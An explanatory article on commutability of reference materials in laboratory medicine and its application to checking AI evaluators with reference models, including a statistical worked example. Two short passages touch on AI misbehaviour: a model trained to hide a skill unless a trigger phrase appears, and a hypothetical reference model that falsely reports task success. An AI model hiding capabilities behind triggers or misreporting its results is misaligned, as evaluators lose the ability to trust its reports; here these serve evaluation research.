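# Commutability of calibration models with frontier AI systems

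## What commutability means in laboratory medicine

Laboratories use reference materials to check and align their instruments. A reference material is commutable when instruments respond to it as they respond to the real samples it stands in for. The term comes from clinical chemistry, but it also bears on whether a team's test results for a new AI system should be trusted because the team got the right answer on a model whose abilities were already known.

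An AI evaluator is an organisation or team that tests an AI system and reports a result. The result may concern a capability, such as how often the system can break into a protected computer, or a tendency, such as whether it misleads its users. Most of the interest is in frontier systems, which are the most capable current models together with the tools and settings evaluators use to test them.

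A language model on its own only produces text. To have it carry out a long task, evaluators put it in a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, a memory and a loop for acting, seeing the outcome and acting again. Elicitation means trying to bring out what a model can do, through better prompts, more attempts or a better scaffold. Evaluators who use different scaffolds or elicitation methods can get different scores from the same model. A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task or that the evaluator did not try hard enough.

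That ambiguity is why someone would want a reference model, an AI model with a known or built-in capability or behaviour. Suppose a developer trains a small model to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a certain phrase. Evaluators who don't know about the phrase look for the skill, and the developer can check whether they found it. Nobody can check their results this way on a new frontier system, because nobody knows the correct answer. However, a method may work on the small model and fail on the frontier system because the two differ in some way unrelated to the skill.

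Laboratory medicine has dealt with the same catch in blood tests for half a century.

### One substance, many instruments

Different manufacturers' instruments for the same blood test often use different chemistry, but a patient who changes hospitals needs the same result from both. The usual remedy is a common reference material, which is stable and has an agreed value. Every manufacturer uses it to set its instruments' scale, in which case it is called a calibrator, or an inspector distributes it to check the scales afterwards.

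A measurand is the quantity that someone intends to measure, such as the concentration of glucose in blood. A measurement procedure is the full written specification of how to measure it, including the reagents, calibrators and equipment. *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 1* (Miller, Schimmel and colleagues, 2017), guidance from the international federation for clinical chemistry (IFCC), distinguishes the procedure from the physical device. A manufacturer may build hundreds of devices to one procedure, and a finding about one device is assumed to hold for the rest.

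The matrix is everything in a sample except the measurand, and a matrix effect is a change in the measurement caused by something in the matrix. Reference materials are prone to matrix effects because fresh blood does not keep, so it has to be processed. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification*, describe how the European Commission's Joint Research Centre made three materials for measuring metals in blood. Its staff added calcium to donated blood to bind the anticoagulant, burst the cells with ultrasound, let the blood clot, filtered out the debris, spiked the liquid with metals and freeze-dried it. Hospital laboratories usually test whole blood without this processing. The difference is a reason to test a material, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong with it. The team found no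 significant difference between the materials and patient samples in 35 of 40 comparisons, although most of the formal verdicts were inconclusive.

*Commutability of reference and control materials* (Braga and Panteghini, 2019) lists other causes of non-commutability in the matrix, including cloudiness, acidity, viscosity and preservatives. The measured substance itself can also be the cause, for instance when a protein comes from an animal or has partly lost its shape.

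Wang, Plebani and colleagues (2020), in *Commutability of external quality assessment materials for point‐of‐care glucose testing*, compared three kinds of check material on five glucose meters, using a hospital laboratory analyser as the reference. The materials were a commercial control of water, glucose and haemoglobin, pooled human serum (blood without its cells and clotting factors), and whole blood prepared by the team. By the more lenient of two statistical tests, the whole blood matched patient samples on all five meters, the serum on two and the commercial control on one. By the stricter test, the whole blood passed on two meters, and the other materials mostly failed or gave inconclusive results. Although the serum came from real patients, it did badly on these meters, which are made for whole blood.

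### The definition

The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, the standard dictionary of measurement science, calls a reference material commutable if the results from two measurement procedures are related in nearly the same way for the material as for patient samples. For example, if the second procedure gives results 10% higher than the first on patient samples, it should also give results about 10% higher on the material. IUPAC, the international chemists' union, gives the same definition in its terminology entry *commutability of a reference material* (2021), and adds that the material is usually a calibrator and the samples it stands in for are usually routine ones. *Understanding and Implementing Commutability* (Miller, 2019) says more plainly that, for a commutable material, the same amount of measurand in the material and in patients' samples gives the same response in different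 measuring systems.

A material can be commutable even if the two procedures disagree. If their results for the material differ by 10%, their results for patient samples must show the same 10% gap. "Closely" also needs a numerical limit, which Miller and colleagues think should depend on how much error a medical decision can tolerate. Commutability is a property of a material, though Braga and Panteghini still find colleagues who mistakenly apply the term to instruments or methods.

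A made-up example shows what happens when a reference material lacks commutability. Instruments A and B both work well on patient blood, where A gives 2 units of signal for every unit of the substance and B gives 5. The reference material contains 100 units of the substance and a stabiliser that does not affect A's signal but weakens B's by a fifth. Both manufacturers set their scales so that the material reads 100, which means A's software divides its signal by 2 and B's divides by 4.

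| Sample | True amount | Signal on A | Result on A | Signal on B | Result on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference material | 100 | 200 | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Patient 1 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 200 | 50 |
| Patient 2 | 60 | 120 | 60 | 300 | 75 |
| Patient 3 | 80 | 160 | 80 | 400 | 100 |

Both instruments read the reference material correctly, so an inspector who checked them with it would pass both. But B reads 25% too high on every patient. If doctors treat anyone below 70 units, patient 2 gets treatment at the hospital that uses A but not at the one that uses B. Neither instrument is broken. If B's manufacturer had set its scale on patient blood, it would have divided by 5 and B would have matched A, so the shared material caused the disagreement it should have removed. Linsinger and colleagues warn of this outcome.

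The inspector can also make the opposite error and fail an accurate instrument. Suppose B was instead calibrated with patient blood, so that it is right on every patient, and the inspector uses the material only as a check. B reads 80 on the material, but the label says 100, so the inspector fails B.

Something similar to what the table shows happened with tests for thyroid-stimulating hormone, a routine measure of thyroid function. Braga and Panteghini describe a study of 16 commercial assays whose makers all claimed to have aligned them to the same World Health Organization standard. Results on 40 patient samples varied by 35%, which they attribute to the standard's noncommutability. They contrast this with a NIST material for creatinine, a marker of kidney function. Its producers tested its commutability when they released it and found it commutable for most commercial assays, and it brought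 those assays' results into agreement.

### Where the concept came from

The term "commutability" was first used in work on enzymes. Laboratories usually measure an enzyme by its activity, or how fast it drives a reaction, and the result depends on the conditions of the procedure. Reference materials often contained animal enzymes, so it was unclear whether a change of procedure would shift the reading on a pig enzyme by as much as the reading on a human one. In 1973, Fasce and colleagues called a material commutable if its activity changed between assays in the same way as the activity of the same enzyme in human serum. Animal enzymes sometimes met this criterion. For example, in *Enzyme reference materials*, Moss reports excellent commutability for a pig-kidney preparation of one enzyme used in liver tests.

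Chemists gradually extended the term to all reference materials. According to Braga and Panteghini, the field's standard textbook did not mention it until its fourth edition in 2006. International standards now make producers responsible for showing that their materials are commutable. Practice lags behind these standards in external quality assessment (also called proficiency testing), where organisers send one sample to many laboratories and compare the results. Testing for commutability is expensive and frozen patient samples are awkward to ship, so organisers often assume that their samples are commutable because of how they prepared them.

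### The vitamin D study of 2025

Doctors judge a patient's vitamin D status by total 25-hydroxyvitamin D in serum. The total is the sum of two closely related molecules, a D3 form and a D2 form, and the D2 form can run high in people who take vitamin D2 supplements. Wise, Cavalier and colleagues (2025), in *Commutability assessment of new standard reference materials (SRMs) for determining serum total 25-hydroxyvitamin D*, tested three new materials from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). All three consist of pooled human serum, and each is unusual in a way that real patients can be:

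- SRM 2969 has a low total, 13.9 nanograms per millilitre, near the level at which the risk of deficiency rises.
- SRM 2970 has a lot of the D2 form: 23.5 of its 33.1 nanograms.
- SRM 1949 comes in four versions, one from women who were not pregnant and one from each trimester of pregnancy.

The assays were of two types. Mass spectrometry separates molecules and identifies them by mass. Ligand binding assays, most of them immunoassays, use an antibody or another binding protein to capture the vitamin. Twelve laboratories ran 17 different ligand binding assays, and eight laboratories ran nine mass spectrometry assays. Every laboratory received single-donor serum from 50 healthy people, with the six reference samples placed among the donor samples, and made 160 measurements for each assay. The team then compared each assay with NIST's reference values, first on the donor samples and then on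 the reference samples.

The team had to decide how large a discrepancy a material could show and still be called commutable. It started from an earlier finding that an assay needs a measurement uncertainty below 13.6% to detect the change that supplements produce in a patient. The IFCC advises allowing three eighths of the total uncertainty for noncommutability, which gives 5.1%. Multiplying by the square root of three converts that uncertainty into a maximum acceptable bias of 8.8%.

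Wise and colleagues deem all three materials commutable on mass spectrometry. That is slightly generous, since by the IFCC's method several of the samples were inconclusive on five of the nine assays. Among the 17 ligand binding assays, SRM 2969 was noncommutable on three and SRM 2970 on seven, though another passage in the paper gives two and six. SRM 2970 was commutable on only three and inconclusive on the other seven. The pregnancy samples did worst. On all but two of the ligand binding assays, at least one trimester was noncommutable or inconclusive.

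The failures have different chemical causes. With SRM 2970, the problem is the measurand itself. Many binding assays detect the D2 form less well than the D3 form, and eight of them underestimated it by 14 to 52% in the donor samples. An earlier study that Wise and colleagues cite found that the Abbott ARCHITECT, one of the failing assays, gave 64% of the proper response to D2. If that assay measures D3 correctly, it would report about 24.7 for SRM 2970, a quarter below the true value of 33.1. The failure with SRM 1949 looks like a matrix effect. The concentration of the protein that carries vitamin D in the blood rises during pregnancy, from 212 micrograms per millilitre in the nonpregnant pool to 383 in the third trimester, and the extra protein presumably disturbs the binding.

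Wise and colleagues argue that the materials do behave like patient samples and that the failures come from assays with poor selectivity, which respond to the wrong substances or respond unequally to the right ones. There is good evidence for this. Other researchers had found that three of the same immunoassays read 28 to 51% low in pregnant women, so the pregnancy samples were reproducing an error that occurs with real patients. Miller and colleagues would exclude unselective assays from a commutability study because such assays can disqualify a sound material, but this study deliberately included them.

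The distinction is of limited help to a laboratory that wants to use the material. Calibrating the ARCHITECT with SRM 2970 would raise every result by about a third, so an ordinary patient with hardly any of the D2 form would read a third too high. The material represents people on D2 supplements fairly well but most other people badly. Whether it behaves like patient samples therefore depends on which patients are meant. The choice of donors also changed one of the study's results. By an older statistical method, SRM 2970 passed on a related assay, the Abbott Alinity, when the team compared it with all 50 donors, but failed when they left out the eight with high D2.

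### A property of a material and a pair of procedures

SRM 2970 is commutable between NIST's reference procedure and the Fujirebio assay, but not between the same reference procedure and the DiaSorin assay, even though the vials are identical. Linsinger and colleagues write that commutability is "not a universal property", and a certificate that calls a material commutable is incomplete unless it names the procedures. A laboratory that uses an immunoassay learns very little from a pass on nine mass spectrometry assays. Miller and colleagues therefore want a study to cover every procedure that will use the material. If it can't, they want it to cover a representative range of measurement principles, which makes success with an untested procedure more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

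A material's commutability also depends on the measurand. Braga and Panteghini describe one European serum material that is commutable for albumin and immunoglobulin A but noncommutable for ceruloplasmin. Manufacturers who relied on it for all three proteins got discrepant ceruloplasmin results in patients.

Natural materials can also fail. Linsinger and colleagues mention a hard coal reference material for which a laboratory's in-house method and the international standard method gave different volatile contents. The laboratory had calibrated its method on the other types of hard coal it normally measured.

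Miller and colleagues do not require commutability of a calibrator that a manufacturer supplies for use only with its own procedure. If the calibrator consistently reads 20% low on that procedure, the manufacturer can adjust the assigned value so that patients get correct results. The adjustment works because someone has already measured the discrepancy against patient samples, and it is not valid on any other instrument.

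## What corresponds to what when the idea is applied to AI evaluators

Nobody appears to have published a commutability study of an AI model. The case for applying the idea to AI evaluators rests on laboratory medicine and the statistics of human testing, not on established practice. Related work is also sparse. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, criticises AI evaluation for having little metrology of any kind. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, a list of safety research priorities that drew on more than 100 conference participants, include better metrology for AI risk among the open problems. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) deals with how auditors can tell whether the model now on offer is the one they tested. Anyone who sends a reference model to two teams also needs to know that both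 are testing the same model, but identical copies can still be a poor stand-in for frontier systems.

### The parts and the definition

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any system that can solve more than half of 100 computer break-in tasks, and two teams test new systems against that line. The parts line up like this:

| Laboratory medicine | AI evaluation | In the example |
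|---|---|---|
| Measurand | A capability or tendency, with the conditions that define it | Share of the 100 tasks that a system can solve |
| Patient samples | Frontier systems | This year's leading systems |
| Reference material | Reference model | A small model whose makers trained it to solve 60 of the tasks |
| Measurement procedure | Evaluation procedure: tasks, prompts, scaffold, compute budget, number of attempts, scoring | Procedure A stops each attempt after 50 actions, procedure B after 500 |
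| Measuring system, such as one hospital's analyser | One team's implementation of the procedure | The team's own servers, software versions and settings |
| Medically relevant difference | A difference that would change a safety decision | A gap that moves a system across the 50% line |

The evaluation procedure includes so many components because changing any of them can change the score. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats a benchmark result as the joint product of a model, an instrument and a protocol. A full record of the result would include the benchmark's version, the prompting, the resource budget, the judge and the date.

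Evaluators have to choose what counts as part of an AI system, whereas a blood sample is simply what is in the vial. Tools that the developer ships with the model belong to the system, while a scaffold that the evaluator supplies belongs to the procedure. If two teams make this choice differently, they are testing different things under the same name.

The last row is also harder to fill in than its medical counterpart. Linsinger and colleagues set their limit for acceptable noncommutability at the median of the tolerance limits that six proficiency-testing providers had set, but even that limit was too strict to confirm with a feasible number of measurements. AI evaluators have no such providers, so they have to base the limit on the decision. In the example, a 20-point error is harmless for a system that can solve 10 tasks, while a 3-point error matters for one that can solve 51.

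A reference model is commutable if the relation between two evaluation procedures' results on it matches the relation between their results on a population of frontier systems, to within a limit fixed in advance. Commutability applies only to a stated measurand, pair of procedures and population.

Let A(s) and B(s) be the average results of the two procedures on a system s, and let f be the rule that predicts A(s) from B(s) across the frontier population. A reference model r is commutable if A(r) differs from f(B(r)) by no more than the limit C.

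The phrase "a commutable model" is therefore incomplete, like a medical certificate that leaves out the procedures. Vierbaum, Kaiser and colleagues, who write from an organisation that runs proficiency tests for medical laboratories, want every claim of commutability to state the criterion as well (*Experiences and challenges for EQA providers in assessing the commutability*, 2024). For AI models, the claim should also name the frontier systems and the date.

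### A perfect score on a noncommutable model

Suppose the small reference model in the example memorized its 60 solutions and carries out each one in about 20 actions. Procedures A and B both correctly report 60. Frontier systems work by trial and error, and half of their solutions take more than 50 actions. For three such systems, B correctly reports 80, 60 and 40, while A reports 40, 30 and 20.

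If an organiser sent out the reference model as a proficiency test, both teams would get full marks, and team A would then clear two systems that are over the safety line. Team A's readings on the frontier systems are half of team B's, so under the rule f, A should give the reference model 30, but it gives 60. This 30-point gap is larger than any sensible limit, so the reference model is noncommutable for this pair of procedures, and team A's perfect score on it was no evidence about its results on frontier systems.

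A real case from food testing looks similar. *The feasibility of harmonizing gluten ELISA measurements* describes recalibrating pairs of commercial gluten tests on one shared material. For one pair, agreement on the test samples rose from 0 to 78%. For another, it rose only from 50 to 67%, although the two tests' results correlated at 0.95 and so seemed to track the same thing. The paper attributes the poor result to noncommutability, but the evidence is suggestive at best, since a third pair that the paper counts as a success also ended at 67%, up from 0.

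Commutability is therefore different from getting a known answer right. It is also different from repeatability, which is the agreement between repeated runs of one procedure on one system. Team A could test the first frontier system ten times and report between 39 and 41 tasks solved every time, even though the system can solve 80.

Construct validity concerns whether a score measures what its name claims. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HarmBench, a set of requests that a safe model should refuse. About a quarter of the items ask for copyrighted text. The paper argues that whether a model reproduces such text depends mostly on what it memorised in training, and much less on whether it tends to decline harmful requests. Even if a reference model were perfectly commutable between two teams running HarmBench with different prompts, both teams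 would still be reporting a mix of refusal and memorisation as refusal.

Resemblance is the property most easily mistaken for commutability. Laboratories calibrate tests for cytomegalovirus, a common virus, with material that contains the real virus, grown in tissue culture. *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices* reports that researchers have found such materials commutable between some laboratory methods and noncommutable between others. In *Exploring the standardization of human nasal antibody measurements*, serum from real people failed when the comparison samples were nasal swabs, while two candidate standards passed. The paper calls commutability an intrinsic property of a standard, but the serum would presumably have passed against other serum. By the same reasoning, a reference model that writes just like a frontier system may still respond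 differently when an evaluator raises the limit on actions.

### Measurement invariance, the counterpart in psychometrics

Psychometricians, who study the statistics of mental tests, have faced a related problem for decades. An exam question about sailing may be harder for children from inland towns than for equally able children from the coast. A test that is free of such differences has measurement invariance. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) gives the formal definition, which goes back to Meredith in 1993: among people with the same value of the underlying trait, scores have the same distribution in every group. Without measurement invariance, comparing groups by their scores is not valid. The paper uses this point to argue against giving language models personality tests made for humans.

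Item response theory makes this testable question by question. In a common version, the probability that a test-taker with ability θ passes an item is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test-takers. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if test-takers with the same θ but from different groups pass it at different rates.

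In AI evaluation, the test-takers are models, and the two groups would be reference models and frontier systems. Suppose invariance holds between the groups and a single ability, θ, underlies all the results. Each procedure's expected score then depends only on θ, so as θ rises, the pair of expected scores from A and B follows the same curve in both groups. Reference models therefore fall on the same curve as frontier systems, apart from random error, so invariance guarantees commutability.

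The converse does not hold. If a quirk inflates the reference model's apparent ability equally under both procedures, its pair of scores moves along the curve relating the procedures but stays on it. Commutability is therefore the weaker requirement and should be easier to meet.

The guarantee also fails when a score mixes several abilities, because two systems can reach the same total with different mixtures. The vitamin D material with an unusual share of the D2 form had this problem. HarmBench seems to have it too. Stewart and colleagues fitted item response models to the answers of 81 models on 398 items. A version with separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and copyright requests predicted held-out answers better than the best one-ability version in all five splits of the data. A reference model that refuses every direct request but recites song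 lyrics on demand would get a middling total that few frontier systems reach in the same way.

Researchers have only recently begun to ask whether items behave alike across AI models, and the answers so far are mixed. Stewart and colleagues looked for DIF by comparing 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models in the same bands of estimated refusal ability. The two developers' models still differed on 13 of the 398 items. When the team matched models separately within each of the three request types, only one item still showed a difference. This drop is only partly reassuring because, as the team admits, the narrower ability estimates come from the same items under test and can absorb a real difference between developers.

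Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, used far more models, 1,823 to 5,000 per benchmark, from five families such as Llama and Qwen. On each of five benchmarks, they kept the half of the items with the least DIF between families and ranked the models again. The overall rankings barely changed. But on four of the benchmarks, 31 to 47% of the pairs from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped places, compared with 11 to 25% when a random half of the items was kept. On the fifth, the low-DIF half caused no more swaps than a random half. Near ties within a family also swapped more often than with random halves on those four benchmarks, but the increase was smaller, so family differences explain only part of the effect.

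This means that two procedures can agree on which systems are strong and which are weak, yet lead to different safety decisions about a system near the threshold.

There is also evidence of a good deal of common structure. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues fitted item response models to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models, and could predict a language model's performance from 1 to 3% of the questions. This is a weaker test than invariance, because oddities in single items average out in a total. They also used person-fit statistics, which flag a test-taker whose passes and failures form an unusual pattern for its ability. These could give early warning of a reference model that passes hard items and fails easy ones.

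*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) offers another tool of this kind, which gives every model and every item a position in a shared space. A model's chance of success on an item depends on the distance between them, as well as on the model's overall performance and the item's easiness. A reference model far from all the frontier systems would be a poor candidate.

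These estimates may be unreliable. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) took item parameters and ability distributions from six benchmarks, simulated answers under 18,000 conditions and ran four common estimation tools on them. The classical tools could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item statistics when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. The simulated answers followed an item response model by design, so the study tests the estimation tools, not whether real AI models fit such a model. Still, a handful of frontier systems plus one or two reference models is the kind of small, clustered set for which the faster tools could be unreliable.

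The classical DIF test also requires groups of equal ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) avoids the test for this reason, since equal ability is hard to define when the language of a test itself shifts overall performance. A small reference model may have no frontier system that matches it in ability. None of these studies compared purpose-built reference models with frontier systems, so nobody knows whether invariance holds between them. The commutability test has the advantage of comparing one procedure's results with another's without estimating θ.

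### Where the analogy strains

A litre of blood contains some amount of glucose whether or not anyone measures it, but it is less clear that an AI system has an amount of hacking ability apart from the effort someone makes to bring it out. Perrier argues that what counts as an AI capability depends on the measurement operations people choose. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) shows that it also depends on the choice of statistics. If capability means average accuracy, two models with the same accuracy are equally capable. Under item response theory, the same two models can have different abilities if the items they got wrong differ in discrimination.

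But laboratory medicine developed commutability for this kind of quantity, enzyme activity. The definition compares the results of procedures with each other and doesn't require a true value that exists apart from every procedure. It does require that both procedures be meant to measure the same stated quantity, and on this point the objection is still partly right. If team A says that it only meant to measure what a system can do in 50 actions, then A and B have different measurands and neither is wrong. "Hacking ability" is too vague to establish whether two procedures measure the same thing, while "tasks solved in 50 actions" is so narrow that only one procedure fits it. A measurand such as "the share of tasks that a skilled user could get the system to solve for 1,000 dollars" is between the two, and it is closer to what a safety decision depends on. Both teams can underestimate it, by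 different amounts.

For some substances, laboratories also have a higher-ranked reference procedure, slow and expensive but trusted, against which they compare the routine ones. AI evaluation has no such procedure, and neither do many blood tests. Vierbaum and colleagues give the example of procalcitonin, which also lacks a primary standard, so organisers can judge a laboratory only against the consensus of its peers. They also describe how a commutability study can compare routine procedures with each other in any combination. Comparing every pair among ten routine procedures takes 45 comparisons, whereas comparing nine routine procedures with a trusted one takes nine.

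Evaluators also learn less from commutability, because two procedures can relate to each other on the reference model just as they do on frontier systems while both miss half of what those systems can do. The known answer built into a reference model only partly makes up for this, because it applies only to that model and is only as reliable as its makers' checks.

The changing population is the most awkward difference. Human blood is much the same from one decade to the next, but developers replace their leading systems within months, and new systems may work in new ways. Laboratory medicine has two shortcuts for other kinds of change, but neither was designed for a change in the patients. *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch* sets out a test of whether a new batch is equivalent to the old one, provided the old batch was properly assessed. *Demonstrating commutability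 of an existing certified reference material* (Miller, Deprez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to add a measurement procedure that the original study left out, by running it alongside an equally selective procedure from that study.

An old verdict can still apply when a new frontier system appears. To check, evaluators can run the new system through both procedures and see whether its results follow the same relation as those of the earlier systems. If they do, the verdict applies to the new system too. The reference model may not need retesting, because a stored copy of a model does not decay. By contrast, IUPAC advises producers to monitor the stability of commutable materials regularly.

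Costa has in effect carried out the frontier half of a commutability study. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, has published two versions of its measurement, and seven systems have results on both. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the new scores against the old is 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A system that scored twice as high as another on the old version would therefore score about 2.3 times as high on the new one. Completing the study would require running a reference model on both versions and checking whether its results fit that line.

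But seven systems is a small sample. By Costa's estimate, detecting a 10% departure from a slope of one for this pair of versions would take 31 systems if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. Medical guidance recommends at least 30 patient samples, and Vierbaum and colleagues doubt that even 30 represent the variety of patients. There may not be 30 frontier systems at once, and the existing ones come from a few developers and share much of their design. An AI commutability study will probably have to accept a wider limit than medical studies do or include some systems that are no longer at the frontier.

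### When the procedure is at fault

Vogeser and Habler (2023), in *Is commutability of a reference material always desirable?*, doubt that a commutable material is always better. They imagine two materials for measuring a drug in blood. Material 1 comes from a person who took the drug, so it also contains the substance the body converts the drug into. Material 2 is the pure drug in a protein solution. Method A responds to both the drug and the converted substance, while method B detects only the drug.

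If material 1 contains 10 units of the drug and 5 of the converted substance, and method A detects 40% of the latter, then A reads 12 on material 1 and B reads 10. On material 2, both read 10. Vogeser and Habler call material 2 commutable and material 1 noncommutable, and conclude that material 1 is more useful because it exposes the flaw in method A.

These labels are reversed under the definition they quote. A patient who takes the drug also gives 12 on A and 10 on B, so material 1 behaves like the patients and material 2 does not. They even describe authentic patient serum as noncommutable, which makes little sense when patient serum is the standard of comparison. They seem to use "commutable" to mean that the two methods agree on a material.

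Their worry still applies after the correction, but in a different form. Suppose material 1 contains 20 units of the converted substance because it came from someone whose body clears that substance slowly. Method A now reads 18 and method B still reads 10, which is far from the relation in ordinary patients. The material looks unsuitable only because method A is unselective. The vitamin D samples from pregnant women failed in much the same way.

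An AI evaluator could make the same mistake. Suppose one procedure counts a task as solved when the system reports success, and another inspects the target computer. If a reference model often claims success falsely and frontier systems do so only occasionally, the two procedures will disagree more on the reference model than on the frontier systems. The reference model is then noncommutable and unsuitable for calibrating either procedure. But discarding it would lose the clearest evidence that the first procedure has a flaw that also distorts its results on frontier systems, though to a smaller extent.

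A reference model that is always honest would hide the flaw, because both procedures agree on it. Vogeser and Habler point out that manufacturers and customers both find it convenient to have a single target value for every instrument, and that this can give the impression that the instruments also agree on patient samples. Developers and evaluators would have the same reasons to like a reference model that everyone passes.

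## How commutability is tested, with a worked example

Even a perfectly commutable reference model would rarely match the frontier systems exactly, because every score contains some chance error. A test of commutability therefore has to distinguish a real mismatch from chance error, and then determine whether it is large enough to matter. *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 2* (Nilsson, Budd and colleagues, 2018) sets out the IFCC's method for doing this, which requires little more than averages and standard errors.

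### The error model

Suppose two procedures, x and y, each measure the same patient sample once. Nilsson and colleagues split the difference between the two results into parts:

y − x = b(μ) + d + e_y − e_x

- μ is the true amount of the measurand in the sample.
- b(μ) is the bias, or the average gap between the procedures on samples that contain that amount. It can be constant or change gradually as μ rises.
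- d is the part of the gap that is peculiar to this sample, for instance because the sample contains a substance that only one procedure picks up.
- e_x and e_y are the random errors of the two procedures, which change with every repeat.

In AI evaluation, x and y would be two evaluators' scores and μ the system's capability. If only the second evaluator's scaffold includes a web browser, and one system is unusually good with browsers, that system has a positive d. Repeating the tests averages out e_x and e_y but not d, because the system is good with browsers every time.

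If each procedure averages k repeats, the gaps scatter around b(μ) with a standard deviation of √(σ_d² + σ_x²/k + σ_y²/k), where each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding term. If σ_d is 2 points and σ_x and σ_y are each 3 points, the scatter is 4.7 points for single runs and 3.2 points for three repeats. More repeats cannot bring it below 2 points, because only more selective procedures can reduce d.

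### From a gap to a verdict

The difference in bias, d_RM, is the gap between the two procedures' results on the reference material minus their average gap on patient samples with a similar amount of the measurand. For an AI reference model, d_RM is the gap between two evaluators' results on that model minus their average gap on a panel, the set of frontier systems that both have tested. A d_RM of zero means that the gap on the reference model equals the average gap on the panel.

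The commutability criterion, C, is the largest d_RM, in either direction, that is acceptable for the intended use. Investigators set C in advance and use the same value for every pair of procedures.

Since d_RM is an estimate, it needs a margin of error. Its standard error is u = √(u_RM² + s²/n), where u_RM is the standard error of the reference material's gap, s is the standard deviation of the gaps on the panel, and n is the number of samples in the panel. This formula assumes that b(μ) is roughly constant. Multiplying u by a coverage factor gives the expanded uncertainty, U. Nilsson and colleagues suggest a factor of 1.9 if there are at least 12 samples and enough repeat measurements of the reference material, which keeps the risk of passing a material just outside C to about 5%.

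There are three possible verdicts:

- **Commutable:** the whole interval from d_RM − U to d_RM + U lies between −C and +C.
- **Noncommutable:** the whole interval lies outside those limits.
- **Inconclusive:** the interval crosses a limit.

If U is larger than C, the interval cannot fit between the limits and no material can pass. A study with too little data is therefore inconclusive, which is safer than passing the material by default.

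### The recommended design

Nilsson and colleagues recommend at least 30 patient samples, measured in random order. Each procedure should measure every sample at least twice in succession, and preferably three times, so that the laboratory can drop one bad reading without losing the sample. The laboratory should measure the reference material at five or more positions spread through the run, with the same number of repeats at each, because readings can shift during a run. AI evaluators have a similar problem when a provider changes the software behind a model during weeks of testing. They could run the reference model at several points during that period.

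The patient samples must have values on both sides of the reference material's value. If b(μ) rises or falls along the scale, the comparison should use only the nearest samples. If few or no samples are nearby, Nilsson and colleagues consider it unacceptable to fit a line and read off the missing value, since no data would show whether the line holds there.

If samples with odd gaps make up less than a tenth of the total and nobody can find a cause, analysts usually exclude them. If the gaps fall into two separate groups, such as one for healthy donors and one for diseased donors, each group needs its own test because the overall average doesn't describe either one.

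As a minimum requirement, U should be less than half of C.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Evaluators A and B run the same 100 tasks on eight frontier systems, using different scaffolds. B's scores are higher than A's by 6, 9, 4, 8, 11, 5, 7 and 10 points. The average gap is 7.5 points, with a standard deviation of 2.45, and the size of the gap does not depend on how strong the system is. The evaluators have agreed on a C of 3 points. They also test three candidate reference models, for which B's scores are 1, 6 and 7.5 points higher than A's. Each of these gaps has a standard error of 0.8.

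The standard error of the panel's average gap is 2.45/√8, or 0.87. Combining it with the reference model's 0.8 gives u = √(0.87² + 0.8²) = 1.18. Eight systems are too few for the coverage factor of 1.9, so the evaluators use 2, which makes U about 2.4.

| Reference model | Gap (B − A) | d_RM | Interval (d_RM ± U) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −6.5 | −8.9 to −4.1 | Noncommutable |
| 2 | 6 | −1.5 | −3.9 to 0.9 | Inconclusive |
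| 3 | 7.5 | 0 | −2.4 to 2.4 | Commutable |

Model 1 is the worst of the three for calibration, although an organiser looking for a model that everyone scores alike would choose it because A and B almost agree on it. If B used model 1 to align its scores with A's, it would subtract 1 point and still score frontier systems 6.5 points higher than A on average. If B used model 3, it would subtract 7.5 points, which would remove the average gap.

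Model 3 also passed partly by luck. With U at 2.4, a reference model passes only if its measured d_RM is within about 0.6 points of zero. A model whose true d_RM is zero would pass only about 40% of the time, and the test would almost always be inconclusive otherwise. If U were half of C, the same model would pass about 95% of the time, which is a good reason for the minimum requirement.

### Why the older test favours imprecise procedures

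Previously, laboratories commonly tested commutability by fitting a regression line to the patient samples' results on the two procedures. They then drew a 95% prediction interval around the line, the band in which a further patient sample would fall 95% of the time. The reference material passed if it fell inside the band.

Noisier procedures produce a wider band, which makes it easier for a model to pass. In the example, the average gap is constant, so the band is an interval around it, from about 1.4 to 13.6 points. Model 1 narrowly fails and the other two pass. Suppose B's scoring becomes less consistent and the standard deviation of the gaps doubles to 4.9 points. The band then stretches from about −4.8 to 19.8 points, and model 1 passes although its gap is still 6.5 points from the average. Under the IFCC's method, the same change raises U to 3.8, and the results for all three models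 are inconclusive.

Miller and colleagues illustrate this with five materials that all get a conclusive result when both procedures are precise. When a noisier procedure replaces one of them and C stays the same, three of the five results become inconclusive.

Nilsson and colleagues have two further objections to the older test. First, a result inside the band means only that the test did not detect a difference between the material and patient samples, which is weaker than showing that they are close. Second, the test ignores the uncertainty of the material's own result, so a material whose true bias lies on the edge of the band passes about half the time.

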